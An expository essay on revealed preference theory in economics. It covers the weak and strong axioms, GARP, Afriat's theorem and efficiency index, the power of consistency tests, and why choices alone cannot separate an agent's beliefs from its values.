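# Inferring preferences from choices: what an observer can learn, which menus to offer, and how strategic agents limit the inference

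## Menus, preferences and what one choice reveals

Economists use revealed preference theory to infer what an agent prefers from what it chooses. The agent may be a person, a household, a firm or a machine. An observer sees which options were on offer and which one the agent took, and infers a ranking of the options. For example, if someone takes tea when coffee was also available, the observer infers that they like tea at least as much as coffee. Most of the theory concerns how much an observer can learn this way from many choices, and when the inference fails.

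### From satisfaction to choices

Nineteenth-century economists mostly agreed that people act in pursuit of pleasure, and that the amount of pleasure each option yields largely determines what they do. On this view, preferring one thing to another meant getting more pleasure from it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), Vilfredo Pareto argued in the early twentieth century that nobody could measure pleasure accurately, so social scientists should say only whether one option gives more pleasure than another, less, or the same amount. Preference then became the basic notion, and utility (the economists' word for satisfaction) became a way of representing preferences.

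The American economist Paul Samuelson thought even this left too much psychology in place. In his 1938 article *A Note on the Pure Theory of Consumer's Behaviour*, he complained that once economists stopped treating utility as a psychological quantity, it could explain behaviour only circularly. A shopper bought something because it had more utility, and the evidence that it had more utility was that the shopper bought it. Samuelson proposed starting instead from prices and purchases, which anyone can record.

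His argument, which Border (2012), in *Introductory Notes on Preference and Rational Choice*, quotes at length, is easy to follow with numbers. Suppose bread and milk both cost $1, and a shopper spends $10 on 4 loaves and 6 bottles. A basket of 6 loaves and 2 bottles would have cost $8. The shopper could have had it and did not take it, so the shopper selected the first basket over the second. Samuelson's postulate is that the same shopper does not also select the second over the first. If at some later prices the shopper buys 6 loaves and 2 bottles, the old basket must by then cost more than the new one. With bread at $1 and milk at $3 it does ($22 against $12), and nothing is amiss. With bread at $3 and milk at $1 the old basket costs $18 and the new one $20, and the postulate fails. In symbols, write p·x for the cost of basket x at prices p, and let the shopper buy x⁰ at prices p⁰ and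 a different basket x¹ at prices p¹. Then

p⁰·x¹ ≤ p⁰·x⁰ implies p¹·x⁰ > p¹·x¹.

This is the original form of the weak axiom of revealed preference. Samuelson showed that a consumer with well-behaved preferences always satisfies it. According to Isaac's lecture notes on the theory's history, he left open whether a consumer could satisfy the axiom without having any underlying preference. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker introduced the strong axiom, which also rules out contradictions across a chain of purchases. He proved that demand satisfies the strong axiom exactly when some well-behaved preference could have generated it. In 1960 David Gale constructed a pattern of demand that satisfies the weak axiom but violates the strong one, which showed that the weak axiom alone does not guarantee such a preference.

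In 1959, Kenneth Arrow applied the weak axiom to choices from any finite set of options, whether or not prices and incomes had produced that set. This removes the gap that Houthakker had to fill, as an example with three options can show. Samuelson and Houthakker had also assumed that the observer knows what the consumer would buy at every possible price, as Demuynck and Hjertstrand (2019) point out in *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*. Sydney Afriat's 1967 theorem instead applies to the finite records that real observers have.

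Samuelson's larger ambition, to define preferences by choices and so do without mental states, has had fewer followers than his axiom. Most economists today treat a preference as something in the agent's mind that choices give evidence of. Samuelson himself had softened his position by 1947, when he allowed that the two approaches could complement each other. *Paul Samuelson and Revealed Preference Theory* (Hands 2014) uses Samuelson's archive to study how far he changed his mind, and describes revealed preference as a broad programme that contains several distinct theories.

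### Menus, choice functions and rankings

A *menu* is the set of options from which an agent chooses on one occasion. A budget, for example, is the menu of all bundles of goods that the agent can afford at given prices and income. A *choice function* assigns to each menu the one option that the agent would choose from it. It describes the agent's behaviour completely but doesn't include the reasons for it. No observer ever sees the whole choice function of an agent of any complexity, since even ten options make more than a thousand menus.

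Any inference from an agent's choices depends on a prior judgement about which options the agent was choosing between, and that judgement can be hard to make. Border imagines a cafeteria customer who has the burrito on Monday, the pasta on Tuesday and the sushi on Wednesday. An observer could read this as three choices from one menu, in which case the customer seems not to care much which dish it is. The observer could also read it as a single choice of a varied week from a menu of possible weeks, in which case there is only one observation and almost nothing follows from it.

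A *preference* is a ranking of the options that is complete and transitive. Complete means that it compares any two options, and transitive means that an agent that prefers a to b and b to c also prefers a to c. For now, assume the ranking has no ties. Osborne and Rubinstein (2023) note in *Models in Microeconomic Theory* that an agent that is indifferent between all options could choose anything from any menu, so a theory that allowed ties without limit would fit every possible behaviour. A preference *rationalises* a choice function if the agent's choice from every menu is the highest-ranked option on that menu.

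"Rational" in this sense describes the pattern of choices and places no limit on what the agent may want. Border gives the example of a person with a great fear of odd numbers who ranks $2 above $1,001 and $1,001 above $1. This person chooses $2 over $1,001 but is still rational, because a preference rationalises every choice they make.

A *utility function* u assigns a number to each option, with higher numbers for preferred options. If there are finitely many options, one always exists, because the lowest-ranked option can be given 1, the next 2, and so on. The numbers are convenient because "takes the best option" becomes "maximises u", but they carry less information than they seem to. Suppose an agent ranks b above a above c. The numbers 3, 2, 1 describe its choices, and so do 1,000, 2, 1, because the same option has the largest number in any menu. Choices between certain outcomes therefore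 reveal the order of an agent's preferences but not their strength, and however many such choices an observer sees, they can't show whether the agent finds b slightly better than a or vastly better.

Choices involving gambles can reveal more than the order of an agent's preferences. Suppose the same agent finds a for certain exactly as good as a lottery that gives b with probability 0.9 and c with probability 0.1. If we set the utility of c at 0 and b at 1, then a has utility 0.9, close to b. If the matching probability of b had been 0.2, the order would be the same, but a would be close to c. Frank Ramsey in the 1920s, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, built utility scales this way. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature in Celsius. The scale describes how the agent trades off chances of getting the options and, unlike the older notion of utility,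 does not measure pleasure.

### What a choice from three options shows

Option x is *revealed preferred* to option y if an observer has seen the agent choose x from a menu that also contained y. From one choice, the observer can therefore compare the chosen option with each rejected option, but not the rejected options with each other.

An agent can rank three options, a, b and c, in six ways, and each ranking determines what the agent would choose from any menu of two or three of them.

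| Ranking, best first | From {a,b,c} | From {a,b} | From {a,c} | From {b,c} | Survives a choice of b from {a,b,c}? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a, b, c | a | a | a | b | no |
| a, c, b | a | a | a | c | no |
| b, a, c | b | b | a | b | yes |
| b, c, a | b | b | c | b | yes |
| c, a, b | c | a | c | c | no |
| c, b, a | c | b | c | c | no |

Suppose the observer offers all three options and the agent takes b. This choice reveals that the agent prefers b to both a and c, which rules out four rankings. The remaining two differ only on the menu {a,c}, so an observer who wants to find the ranking should offer that menu next. Osborne and Rubinstein use the same method in a general proof. They offer every option, remove the one the agent picks, and repeat with the rest. With n options, n − 1 choices give the full order, provided the agent has one.

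The axioms test that proviso. The **weak axiom** requires that an agent that chooses x when y is available never chooses y when x is available. (Border counts four versions of the axiom for agents that may pick several options at once, but they coincide when each menu yields a single pick.) An agent that takes b from {a,b,c} and then a from {a,b} violates the axiom, because each option is revealed preferred to the other. No row of the table contains both choices.

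The **strong axiom** extends the ban to chains. If the agent chooses x when y is available, and y when z is available, then it never chooses z when x is available, and likewise for chains of any length. The case to keep in mind is an agent that takes

- a from {a,b},
- b from {b,c},
- c from {a,c}.

No ranking produces these choices, because a would have to rank above b, b above c, and c above a. The choices still satisfy the weak axiom. No two options appear together on more than one of these menus, so the choice between them cannot reverse from one menu to another.

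When this agent chooses from all three options at once, any choice violates the weak axiom. If it takes a, it rejects c, which it earlier chose over a. Likewise, if it takes b, it rejects a, and if it takes c, it rejects b. This is why Arrow's wider class of menus made the strong axiom redundant. Amartya Sen later showed that the argument needs only menus of two and three options. An observer who can set the menus therefore doesn't need the strong axiom, but one who can only watch purchases at market prices does, because the market may never offer the menu that would expose the cycle.

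With three options, there are two possible picks from each of the three pairs and three from the full set, which makes 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24 choice functions. Osborne and Rubinstein point out that only six of these fit a ranking. The other eighteen all violate the weak axiom. Observing that an agent is consistent is therefore informative, but only modestly so with three options, because an agent that picked at random from each menu would still be consistent one time in four.

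### Four questions about a record of choices

An observer with a list of menus and the choice made from each can ask four questions, and it is easy to mistake an answer to one for an answer to another.

1. Does any preference fit the choices?
2. Which preference is it?
3. What motive lies behind it?
4. Did the agent have a reason to choose otherwise than it prefers?

The axioms test only whether some preference ranking fits the observed choices. The agent that took b from {a,b,c} satisfies them trivially, but two rankings are still possible. One further choice, from {a,c}, would identify the preference. A hundred further choices from {a,b} and {b,c} would not, because b is ranked first in both rankings.

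Even a complete ranking may not reflect the agent's own view of the options. Rubinstein and Salant (2008), in *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, distinguish behavioural preferences, the ranking that describes what someone chooses, from mental preferences, the person's actual attitude to the options. They imagine a man whose happiness an observer could measure and who, through a fault or a bad rule of thumb, always takes the option that makes him least happy. His choices are consistent, but the ranking that fits them is the reverse of his real one. The example is extreme, but the standard approach is to assume that the two rankings match, and choices alone cannot confirm this.

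A choice may not reveal a person's motive, the reason an option ranks where it does. In another of Rubinstein and Salant's examples, someone receives the files of two job candidates, A and B, stacked in alphabetical order, and chooses A. The observer concludes that this person thinks A is the better candidate, but the person never read the files and likes whatever is on top. Choosing A over B is consistent with both explanations as long as the files arrive in the same order. Reversing the stack would distinguish them. Similarly, a donation may not show whether the donor cares about the recipients or about being seen to give.

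Philosophers disagree about whether some agents have any motives behind their choices. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, those who take preferences to be states of mind deny that machines and institutions have them, but accept that such agents can behave as if they chose by a ranking. The axioms apply to that behaviour in either case, so an observer can ask even of a thermostat whether a ranking fits its choices and whether those choices identify a single ranking.

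An agent may also prefer one option but have a reason to take another. Osborne and Rubinstein describe a woman choosing between parties. Invited by A and by her good friend B1, she goes to B1's. When B2, another good friend who is on tense terms with B1, also invites her for the same evening, she goes to A's, because either friend might take it badly if she chose the other. These two choices violate the weak axiom, and an observer who saw both might call her confused, though she knows whose company she likes. An observer who saw only evenings with all three invitations would do worse, because the woman would go to A's every time without violating any axiom, and the observer would wrongly infer that she ranks A first.

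## Testing for a stable preference and recovering it from limited data

An observer of real purchases usually has only a short list of shopping trips, with the prices on each trip and the basket the shopper bought. Sydney Afriat's 1967 theorem gives the conditions under which one fixed preference could have produced the whole list. When those conditions hold, the theorem also provides a utility function that fits the purchases. Many others usually fit too, so the observer usually can't identify the shopper's preference exactly.

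### The generalised axiom

The strong axiom leaves no room for ties. A shopper who finds two baskets equally good may buy one on Monday and the other on Tuesday at the same prices, and there is nothing inconsistent in that. The *generalised axiom of revealed preference*, or GARP, allows for ties by separating two kinds of evidence. Write pᵗ for the prices on trip t and xᵗ for the basket that the shopper bought. Then

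- xᵗ is revealed preferred to y if y cost no more than xᵗ on trip t (pᵗ·y ≤ pᵗ·xᵗ);
- xᵗ is *strictly* revealed preferred to y if y cost less (pᵗ·y < pᵗ·xᵗ).

The strict version assumes that more is better. If y cost less than xᵗ, the shopper could have afforded y plus a little more of everything but still chose xᵗ, so xᵗ must be better than y, not merely as good. The assumption also rules out total indifference, which would fit any purchases.

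A list of purchases satisfies GARP if it contains no chain in which x¹ is revealed preferred to x², x² to x³, and so on up to xᴷ, while xᴷ is strictly revealed preferred to x¹. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024) state in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* that with only two goods, checking pairs of purchases for violations of the weak axiom is enough. With three or more goods, the observer also has to check longer chains.

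### Afriat's theorem

Afriat proved that a finite list of purchases satisfies GARP exactly when there is a number uᵗ and a positive number λᵗ for each trip such that, for every two trips s and t,

uˢ ≤ uᵗ + λᵗ pᵗ·(xˢ − xᵗ).

These are the *Afriat inequalities*. uᵗ is the utility of the basket from trip t, and λᵗ is the utility of one more dollar on that trip. pᵗ·(xˢ − xᵗ) is the extra money that the shopper would have needed on trip t to buy the basket from trip s, and is negative if that basket was cheaper. The utility of xˢ can therefore exceed the utility of xᵗ by no more than the extra money was worth on trip t. *New developments in revealed preference theory* (2019) describes this as fitting the data to first-order conditions, the equations that hold at an optimum, where a shopper can't gain by moving a dollar from one good to another.

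An observer who has found such numbers can write down a utility function straight away:

U(x) = the smallest, over all trips t, of uᵗ + λᵗ pᵗ·(x − xᵗ).

Each trip contributes one linear function, which gives xᵗ the value uᵗ and adds λᵗ for every dollar that a basket would have cost more than xᵗ on that trip. If the shopper could afford basket y on trip t, that trip's function gives y at most uᵗ, so U(y) is at most uᵗ. The inequalities guarantee that no other trip's function gives xᵗ less than uᵗ, so U(xᵗ) is exactly uᵗ. U therefore fits the purchases, because no basket the shopper could afford on a trip has a higher utility than the one they bought.

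Linear programming can find the numbers quickly. Dziewulski and colleagues also give a recipe that works down the revealed ranking from the top. Baskets at the top get u = 0 and λ = 1. On each lower level, the observer sets u low enough to stay under the ceilings set by higher levels, and λ high enough that the better baskets fit under the new ceilings. GARP ensures that baskets on the same level do not conflict.

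The function U is concave, which means roughly that extra units add less and less utility. Afriat's theorem implies that if the purchases fit any preference for more, they also fit a concave, increasing utility function. An observer therefore can't use purchases from ordinary budgets to test whether an agent's utility is concave.

### Two shoppers with the same budgets

Ann and Ben each make two shopping trips, with $10 to spend per trip. On the first trip, a loaf of bread costs $1 and a bottle of milk costs $2. On the second, bread costs $2 and milk costs $1. The notation (2,4) means 2 loaves and 4 bottles.

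| Basket | Cost on trip 1 | Cost on trip 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ann's (2,4), bought on trip 1 | $10 | $8 |
| Ann's (4,2), bought on trip 2 | $8 | $10 |
| Ben's (6,2), bought on trip 1 | $10 | $14 |
| Ben's (2,6), bought on trip 2 | $14 | $10 |

Ann's purchases contradict each other. She bought (2,4) when (4,2) cost only $8, and then bought (4,2) when (2,4) cost only $8, so each basket is strictly revealed preferred to the other. Her Afriat inequalities are u² ≤ u¹ − 2λ¹ and u¹ ≤ u² − 2λ². Adding them gives 0 ≤ −2(λ¹ + λ²), which is impossible when both λs are positive.

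Ben passes because setting both us to 0 and both λs to 1 satisfies his inequalities, u² ≤ u¹ + 4λ¹ and u¹ ≤ u² + 4λ². With b loaves and m bottles, the resulting utility function is the smaller of b + 2m − 10 and 2b + m − 10, and it gives both of his baskets a utility of 0. But u¹ = 3 and u² = 0 also work. Keeping both λs at 1, the function is then the smaller of b + 2m − 7 and 2b + m − 10, which gives (6,2) a utility of 3 and (2,6) a utility of 0, and swapping the values of u¹ and u² reverses this ranking.

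Ben passes only because each time he bought one basket, he couldn't afford the other. His purchases are equally consistent with preferring (6,2), preferring (2,6) and being indifferent. More generally, if no chain of purchases reveals that x is at least as good as y, then some preference fits all the data and ranks y above x, as *Revealed Price Preference* (2018) explains.

Choices that look like plain mistakes can also pass GARP. Dziewulski and colleagues consider an agent betting on two equally likely outcomes, heads and tails. A ticket that pays $1 on heads costs $2, a ticket that pays $1 on tails costs $1, and the agent spends $2 on one heads ticket. A single purchase can't violate GARP, but the same $2 would have bought two tails tickets, with the same chance of winning $2 instead of $1.

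Conversely, an agent with a consistent preference can fail the test. Suppose that goods come only in whole units and that the agent has $3 to spend and cares only about how many units it gets. It buys the first good when that good costs $3 and the second costs $2, then buys the second when the prices are reversed. These choices violate GARP, even though the agent bought as many units as it could afford each time. The problem disappears if the agent can spend its change on something divisible that it values.

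### Afriat's efficiency index

Long records from real people nearly always contain some violation, so observers also want to know how serious the violations are. In 1973 Afriat proposed a measure called the *critical cost efficiency index*. For a number e between 0 and 1, xᵗ counts as revealed preferred to y only if y cost at most e times what the agent spent on trip t. Lowering e removes comparisons between baskets that cost nearly the same. The index is the highest e at which the violations disappear.

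Ann spent $10 on each trip and rejected a basket that cost $8. At e = 0.9 the threshold is $9, so both comparisons still hold and contradict each other. At e = 0.8 the threshold is $8, which equals the cost of each rejected basket, so neither comparison is strict and the contradiction becomes a tie. The contradiction returns at any higher e, so Ann's index is 0.8.

This is usually interpreted to mean that Ann wasted up to 20% of her budget. On the first trip she spent $10 on (2,4) when $8 would have bought (4,2), the basket she chose over it on the second trip. The index depends on the smallest budget cut that removes the contradiction. If (2,4) had cost $9.50 on the second trip instead of $8, the index would have been 0.95, because dropping that one comparison would have removed the contradiction.

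Ben's index is 1, but this is not good evidence that his preferences are more stable than Ann's.

### How often would a random shopper pass?

The *power* of a test is the probability that it detects an agent that does not fit the theory. In 1962 Gary Becker considered consumers who choose at random on their budget lines, and in 1987 Stephen Bronars turned this into a measure of power. The observer simulates agents that pick a point uniformly at random on each budget line the real agent faced, and counts how many fail the test.

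We can do this by hand for Ann and Ben's budgets. The two budget lines cross at 3⅓ loaves and 3⅓ bottles, and one third of each line lies inside the other budget. A shopper violates GARP only if both purchases fall in those thirds, as Ann's did. A random shopper does this with probability ⅓ × ⅓ = 1/9, so eight out of nine random shoppers would pass, as Ben did.

If the budgets did not cross, everybody would pass the test. Suppose prices stay the same and income rises from $10 to $15. A shopper who spends the full $15 buys something that $10 could not have bought, so the two purchases cannot contradict each other. An observer would learn nothing about the shopper's consistency from even a thousand such trips.

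The power to detect random choices can vary widely even within one experiment. *Revealing Choice Bracketing* (2020) studies whether people make several decisions separately or treat them as one. Random choices pass a check on one pair of its decisions 43% of the time and a check on another pair 6% of the time. They pass a strong-axiom test of the full set about once in ten million times. Tolerating errors also reduces power. On one pairwise check, allowing two errors raises the random pass rate from 9% to 41%.

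Crawford and Tian (2026), in *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions*, show that the consistency test becomes easier to pass as the number of goods grows, even though the agent has more trade-offs to keep straight. In their example with two crossing budgets, 82% of all pairs of choices satisfy GARP when there are two goods, and about 95% when there are three. For a fixed number of trips, and as long as relative prices keep varying, the share approaches 100% exponentially fast as the number of goods grows.

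To complete a contradictory cycle, an agent must concentrate its spending on goods that were relatively cheap on some other trip. When there are many goods, almost all possible baskets spread the money too evenly for that. A household that passes GARP on supermarket data with hundreds of products has therefore passed a very weak test, unless the record is long. Crawford and Tian find that changes to the design can slow this loss of power but not prevent it.

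Uniformly random choice is also a crude model of an inconsistent person. *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis* (Gauthier, Malhotra and Troccoli Moretti, 2022) reviews some alternatives. One draws the simulated choices from those that real subjects made. Another measures how much the budgets would have to change before a record that passes the test would fail it. Ben's budgets would have to grow by more than 40%, from $10 to over $14, which indicates a weak test.

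Gauthier and colleagues ask how many budgets an observer needs to detect a departure from utility maximisation of a given size. They assume that a small change in prices or income never causes a large jump in what the agent buys. An observer who sees choices from enough randomly drawn budgets can then closely approximate the agent's behaviour everywhere, including at prices the observer never saw. An agent whose behaviour is far enough from that of every utility maximiser will fail the test with high probability. In their simulations with four goods, detecting small departures took large samples. The calculation requires a limit on how sharply demand responds to prices, which observers seldom know, and they present it more as theory than as a ready procedure.

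Another response is to change the starting assumption. A standard test presumes that the agent is rational until it finds a violation, so an agent is more likely to pass when there is little data. Cherchye, Demuynck and colleagues, in *Are Consumers (Approximately) Rational?*, start from the hypothesis that the consumer behaves randomly and reject it only with enough evidence of approximate utility maximisation. Under this approach, two trips like Ben's would establish very little.

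### A demanding test

In *Ever since Ellsberg*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) analyse an experiment with much more power. Each of 154 subjects divided money between three assets under 50 budgets with widely varying prices. Each asset paid out in only one of three possible states. Subjects knew that one state had a probability of one third, but not how the remaining two thirds was split between the other two.

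Only 20 subjects (13%) satisfied GARP exactly, but most of the others came fairly close. Dembo and colleagues computed a stricter version of Afriat's index, which also requires that subjects never prefer a clearly worse gamble, like the heads ticket above, and that they treat the two uncertain states alike. On this version, 68% of subjects still scored above 0.9, compared with 29% on a version that requires them to maximise expected utility with equal probabilities for all three states.

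These figures are better evidence for stable preferences than a perfect pass rate on two budgets would be, but they are evidence only of approximate stability, since a score of 0.9 allows violations worth up to a tenth of the budget.

### Varian's bounds on indifference curves

Once an agent has passed a reasonable test, the observer can try to learn what it prefers. Afriat's construction supplies one utility function that fits the choices, but as Ben's case showed, other functions that fit may rank the baskets differently. In 1982 Hal Varian proposed looking for what all the fitting preferences have in common. For any basket, the observer works out which others must be better and which must be worse. The indifference curve through that basket, which joins all the baskets the agent finds equally good, must run between these two groups.

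Suppose Ben makes a third trip with $8 to spend. Both goods cost $1, and he buys (4,4). Each of his earlier baskets would also have cost $8, so (4,4) is revealed preferred to both. We can now ask how many bottles Ben would need, along with 5 loaves, to be as well off as he is with (6,2).

- *At least 2.5 bottles.* On the first trip, 5 loaves and fewer than 2.5 bottles would have cost less than the $10 he spent on (6,2), so any such basket is worse.
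- *At most 3 bottles.* The basket (4,4) is at least as good as (6,2). If mixing two baskets never gives Ben something worse than both, then (5,3), which is halfway between them, is also at least as good as (6,2).

Repeating this for other numbers of loaves gives a band that contains the curve. Before the third trip, the band had no upper limit at 5 loaves, because Ben might have cared so much about bread that no amount of milk would make up for a lost loaf.

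The assumption about mixtures matters a great deal here, but the observer can't confirm it from Ben's purchases, for the same reason that they can't establish that his utility is concave. Without the assumption, the observer could say only that a basket is good enough if it has at least as much of both goods as (6,2) or (4,4). The basket (5,3) doesn't meet that condition, so the upper limit at 5 loaves would rise to 4 bottles.

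Chains of purchases extend the bounds to baskets that were never direct alternatives. On the third trip, (9,0) cost $9, which Ben could not afford. It also cost $9 on the first trip, when he spent $10 on (6,2) instead, so (6,2) is better than (9,0). Since (4,4) is at least as good as (6,2), it must also be better than (9,0).

The third trip still does not show how Ben ranks (6,2) against (2,6). An observer who can set the menus can find out by offering him just those two baskets.

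### When more data settle the preference

*Recovering Preferences from Finite Data* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2017) studies an observer who offers an agent one pair of options after another and, after each choice, picks a preference that fits all the choices so far. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, these preferences approach the same limit no matter which fitting preference the observer picks at each stage. If the agent chooses by a preference of the kind the observer is considering, the limit is that preference.

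One condition is that the options the observer uses must come arbitrarily close to every possible option, and the observer must eventually have the agent choose between every pair of them. If the options left a gap, the agent's preferences inside it could remain unknown forever.

The agent's preference must also be *locally strict*: whenever x is at least as good as y, there are options x′ and y′, very close to x and y respectively, such that the agent strictly prefers x′ to y′. This rules out whole regions of indifference. An observer who sees the agent choose x over y can't tell whether the agent preferred x or was indifferent, and local strictness allows choices between nearby options to make up for this.

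Finally, the set of preferences that the observer considers must be *closed*, meaning that a sequence of preferences in the set can't converge to one outside it. Chambers and colleagues show why with an example. The options are the numbers from 0 to 1, the agent prefers larger numbers, and the observer never offers 0. Consider a candidate preference that ranks 0 level with 1, falls steeply to its lowest point at a tiny number such as 0.001, and rises from there. It agrees with every choice between numbers above 0.001. As the observer offers smaller numbers, candidates with a low point closer to 0 still fit. These candidates converge to a preference that ranks all the other numbers correctly but treats 0, which the agent likes least, as exactly as good as each of them. That preference is not locally strict, so it lies outside the observer's set.

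The conditions are mild for ordinary bundles of goods, where it is enough that the agent always prefers more of every good and satisfies a weakened form of transitivity.

The result also has a version for agents that make mistakes. The observer draws pairs at random, and for each pair the agent is more likely than not to pick the option it prefers. The observer chooses the preference that contradicts the fewest choices, and this estimate approaches the true preference as the data grow. The observer doesn't need to know how often the agent errs or on which pairs. How quickly the estimate improves depends on how varied the candidate preferences are. After any finite number of choices, many preferences usually remain possible, so the theorem is a reason to collect more well-chosen data but doesn't guarantee that a ranking inferred from a few choices is correct.

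### Putting prices on survey answers

Someone who rates their agreement with a statement from 0 to 10 has an ideal answer, and answers above it may be as bad as answers below it. This violates the assumption behind everything so far, that more is better, or at least that the agent can always find an improvement. *Concave Rationalization with an Ideal Point* (Seror, 2026) adapts Afriat's approach to this case with a *priced survey method*, in which respondents answer the same questions repeatedly under different budgets.

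In the application, 469 people in France rated two statements: that policies should support disadvantaged groups, and that they should support groups that contribute to the economy. Participants first answered freely. In 19 more rounds, each answer had a price and the two answers together had to cost a fixed amount, so raising one meant lowering the other.

Suppose a respondent first answers (8,6), and both prices are 1. Seror's formula sets the budget 4 points below the cost of this free answer, so the two ratings must add up to 10 instead of 14. Other rounds count down from 10, the top of the scale. At the same prices, the ratings must then fall short of 10 by a combined 3 points, so they add up to 17. The respondent therefore has to lower the total in one round and raise it in the other. Further rounds start from the remaining two corners of the answer space, where one rating is counted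 up from the bottom of the scale and the other down from the top.

Each compromise narrows down the respondent's ideal answer. If the ratings must add up to 10 and the respondent picks (6,4), the ideal can't be (9,2), because (7,3) was available and is closer to (9,2) on both questions. The ideal must be at least (6,4) on both questions or at most (6,4) on both. Budgets from different corners rule out different regions, and together they can confine the ideal to a small area.

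A test of consistency needs an assumption to replace "more is better", because otherwise total indifference would again fit any data. Seror requires that, at each observed choice, utility rises towards the ideal. On average, one ideal answer could account for 82% of a respondent's rounds, or about 15 of the 19. For the median respondent, the ideal answers that explained the most rounds covered less than 1% of the answer space. For 35% of respondents, these answers lay in separate regions because different ideals explained different sets of rounds equally well.

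Seror also ran Bronars's comparison, with 100 simulated random respondents for each real one, and none of the simulated respondents was fully consistent. Perfect consistency is therefore hard to achieve by chance, but the real respondents could average 82% without most of them being perfectly consistent. Comparing that average with a typical random respondent's score would be more informative. The budgets also depended on each person's free answers, so different people took different tests. Seror did not pay respondents according to their answers, because paying for consistency would reward the behaviour the survey was meant to measure. A low score might therefore mean that someone had no single ideal answer, or only that they were confused by the sliders or not trying.

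## Why the same behaviour fits different beliefs and goals

The tests in the previous section assumed that the observer knew the agent's options and that the agent saw them the same way. Without that assumption, choices alone can't establish what an agent prefers.

1. An agent's choice depends on what it believes about the options, how much it values the outcomes, and the procedure that takes it from beliefs and values to a choice.
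2. A record of choices contains only the menus and the picks.
3. Different combinations of beliefs, values and procedures can produce the same picks from the same menus.
4. So the record doesn't settle what the agent values unless the observer already knows something about its beliefs and its procedure.

The argument depends mostly on premise 3, as Rubinstein and Salant's case of the two job candidates illustrates. An agent that always takes the top file can look like one that picks the better candidate. If every pile is alphabetical, more data will not correct the mistake. The agent always takes the name that comes first, so its choices satisfy the strong axiom, and the observer would infer a stable ranking of candidates that the agent has never thought about.

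One remedy is to record more than premise 2 allows. Rubinstein and Salant suggest treating a menu as a list whenever the observer can see the order of the options. For example, an agent may take the first acceptable option it comes to, which Herbert Simon named *satisficing*. If the observer ignores the order, the agent appears to take different options from the same menu, and the observer may conclude that it is indifferent between all the acceptable ones. Knowing the order also lets the observer predict which one the agent will take.

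An observer who knows the procedure can even make sense of choices that violate the axioms. In another of their examples, a traveller first rules out any hotel if another has more stars and a lower price, then applies a more complicated rule to the rest. Suppose this traveller chooses hotel a from {a,b,c} but c from {a,c}. No ranking fits these choices, but an observer who knows the procedure can infer that b has more stars than c and costs less, because the traveller stopped choosing c when b was added, even though they didn't choose b.

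### Is a preference something behind the choices?

Philosophers disagree about whether an observer who knew everything an agent would choose could still be wrong about its preferences. *Mentalists* hold that preferences are states of the agent that help to cause its choices. Dietrich and List (2012), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, compare preferences and beliefs to electrons, which scientists can't observe directly but take to be real. Daniel Hausman, another mentalist, understands a preference as a ranking that takes account of everything the agent considers relevant. *Behaviourists* hold that a preference, at least in economics, is only a pattern in what the agent chooses or would choose.

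Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, sets out two standard objections to behaviourism, the view that preferences are just choices. The first is that an observer needs to know what people believe to infer what they prefer, which would be unnecessary if preferences were just choices. For example, if Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi thinking it is avocado cream, an observer who concludes that Sam likes eating wasabi by the spoonful will predict Sam's next meal badly. The second is that economists often explain a choice by citing a preference, which behaviourism makes circular. If preferring falafel just means choosing it, the explanation is just that someone chose falafel because they chose falafel.

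Rubinstein and Salant use a game to raise a related difficulty. Two players each choose a or b. Both like it best when both choose a, next best when both choose b, and least when their choices differ. Neither player can choose between the two matching outcomes, because each controls only one action. Economists still want to say that both players prefer the outcome where both choose a. A behaviourist can reply that each player would choose that outcome if offered it directly, but then the preference depends on a choice that nobody makes in the game.

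*In defence of revealed preference theory* (Thoma 2020) gives probably the best reply to the objection from belief. Thoma accepts that observers need to know an agent's beliefs, but only to describe the options. Sam chose what Sam took to be avocado cream, and the preference is still a pattern of choices between options described in this way. *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences* (Vredenburgh 2020) answers the objection about causes by rejecting the view of explanation behind it. On a unificationist view, a theory explains choices by bringing many of them under a few general patterns.

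Thoma also argues that the detailed rankings in economic models are poor descriptions of anything in people's heads. In *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, she describes someone who drinks coffee one day because she likes the taste, and tea the next day to stay calm for an important meeting. To fit both choices, a ranking has to include options such as "coffee on a day without an important meeting", which are so specific that the drinker may never have formed an attitude to them.

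Beck replies that a preference could be whatever mechanism in the agent settles its choices, conscious or not, including parts that only operate on some days. He imagines an observer who sees the drinker only on days without meetings. A utility function that always ranks coffee above tea fits everything this observer sees, but it is wrong about the mechanism, which would respond to a meeting. This gives the observer a good reason to look for meeting days, although a behaviourist who cares about what the drinker *would* choose has the same reason.

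The dispute matters little for the argument that opened this section, because Thoma's defence concedes that an observer must know how the agent sees its options. That is enough to block an inference from choices alone. The two sides still disagree about cases like the man who always takes whatever makes him least happy. A mentalist can say that his choices misrepresent his preferences, while a behaviourist holds that the man prefers what he chooses and that his happiness is a separate question.

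### A bet on rain

An observer could easily discover Sam's mistake, for instance by asking what was on the spoon. Beliefs about probabilities are harder to separate from values, because an agent that maximises expected utility multiplies the two.

Suppose Carla thinks that the probability of rain tomorrow is 1/2, and that a dollar is worth twice as much to her if it rains, perhaps because she will need a taxi. Dev thinks the probability is 2/3 and values a dollar equally in any weather. An observer offers each of them bets that pay x dollars if it rains and y dollars if it stays dry, where a negative number is a loss. They value these bets as follows:

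- Carla: ½ · 2x + ½ · y = x + ½y
- Dev: ⅔ · x + ⅓ · y = ⅔(x + ½y)

Dev's figure is always two thirds of Carla's, so they rank all possible bets in the same order. Both accept a bet that wins $10 if it rains and loses $15 if it doesn't, and both refuse if the loss is $25. Someone who gives rain a probability of only 1/10, but values money 18 times as much when it rains as when it doesn't, would make the same choices. For any probability of rain strictly between 0 and 1, the observer can find values that fit the bets.

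In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage showed how to derive both probabilities and utilities from choices between bets. According to *Uncertainty and computational complexity*, three of his axioms are meant to ensure that beliefs can be separated from values. But Dev and Carla make the same bets, and those bets satisfy the axioms. An observer who uses Savage's method will conclude that both give rain a probability of 2/3, which is wrong about Carla. The method assumes that a prize is worth the same to the agent whatever happens, and the observer can't tell from the bets whether that is true.

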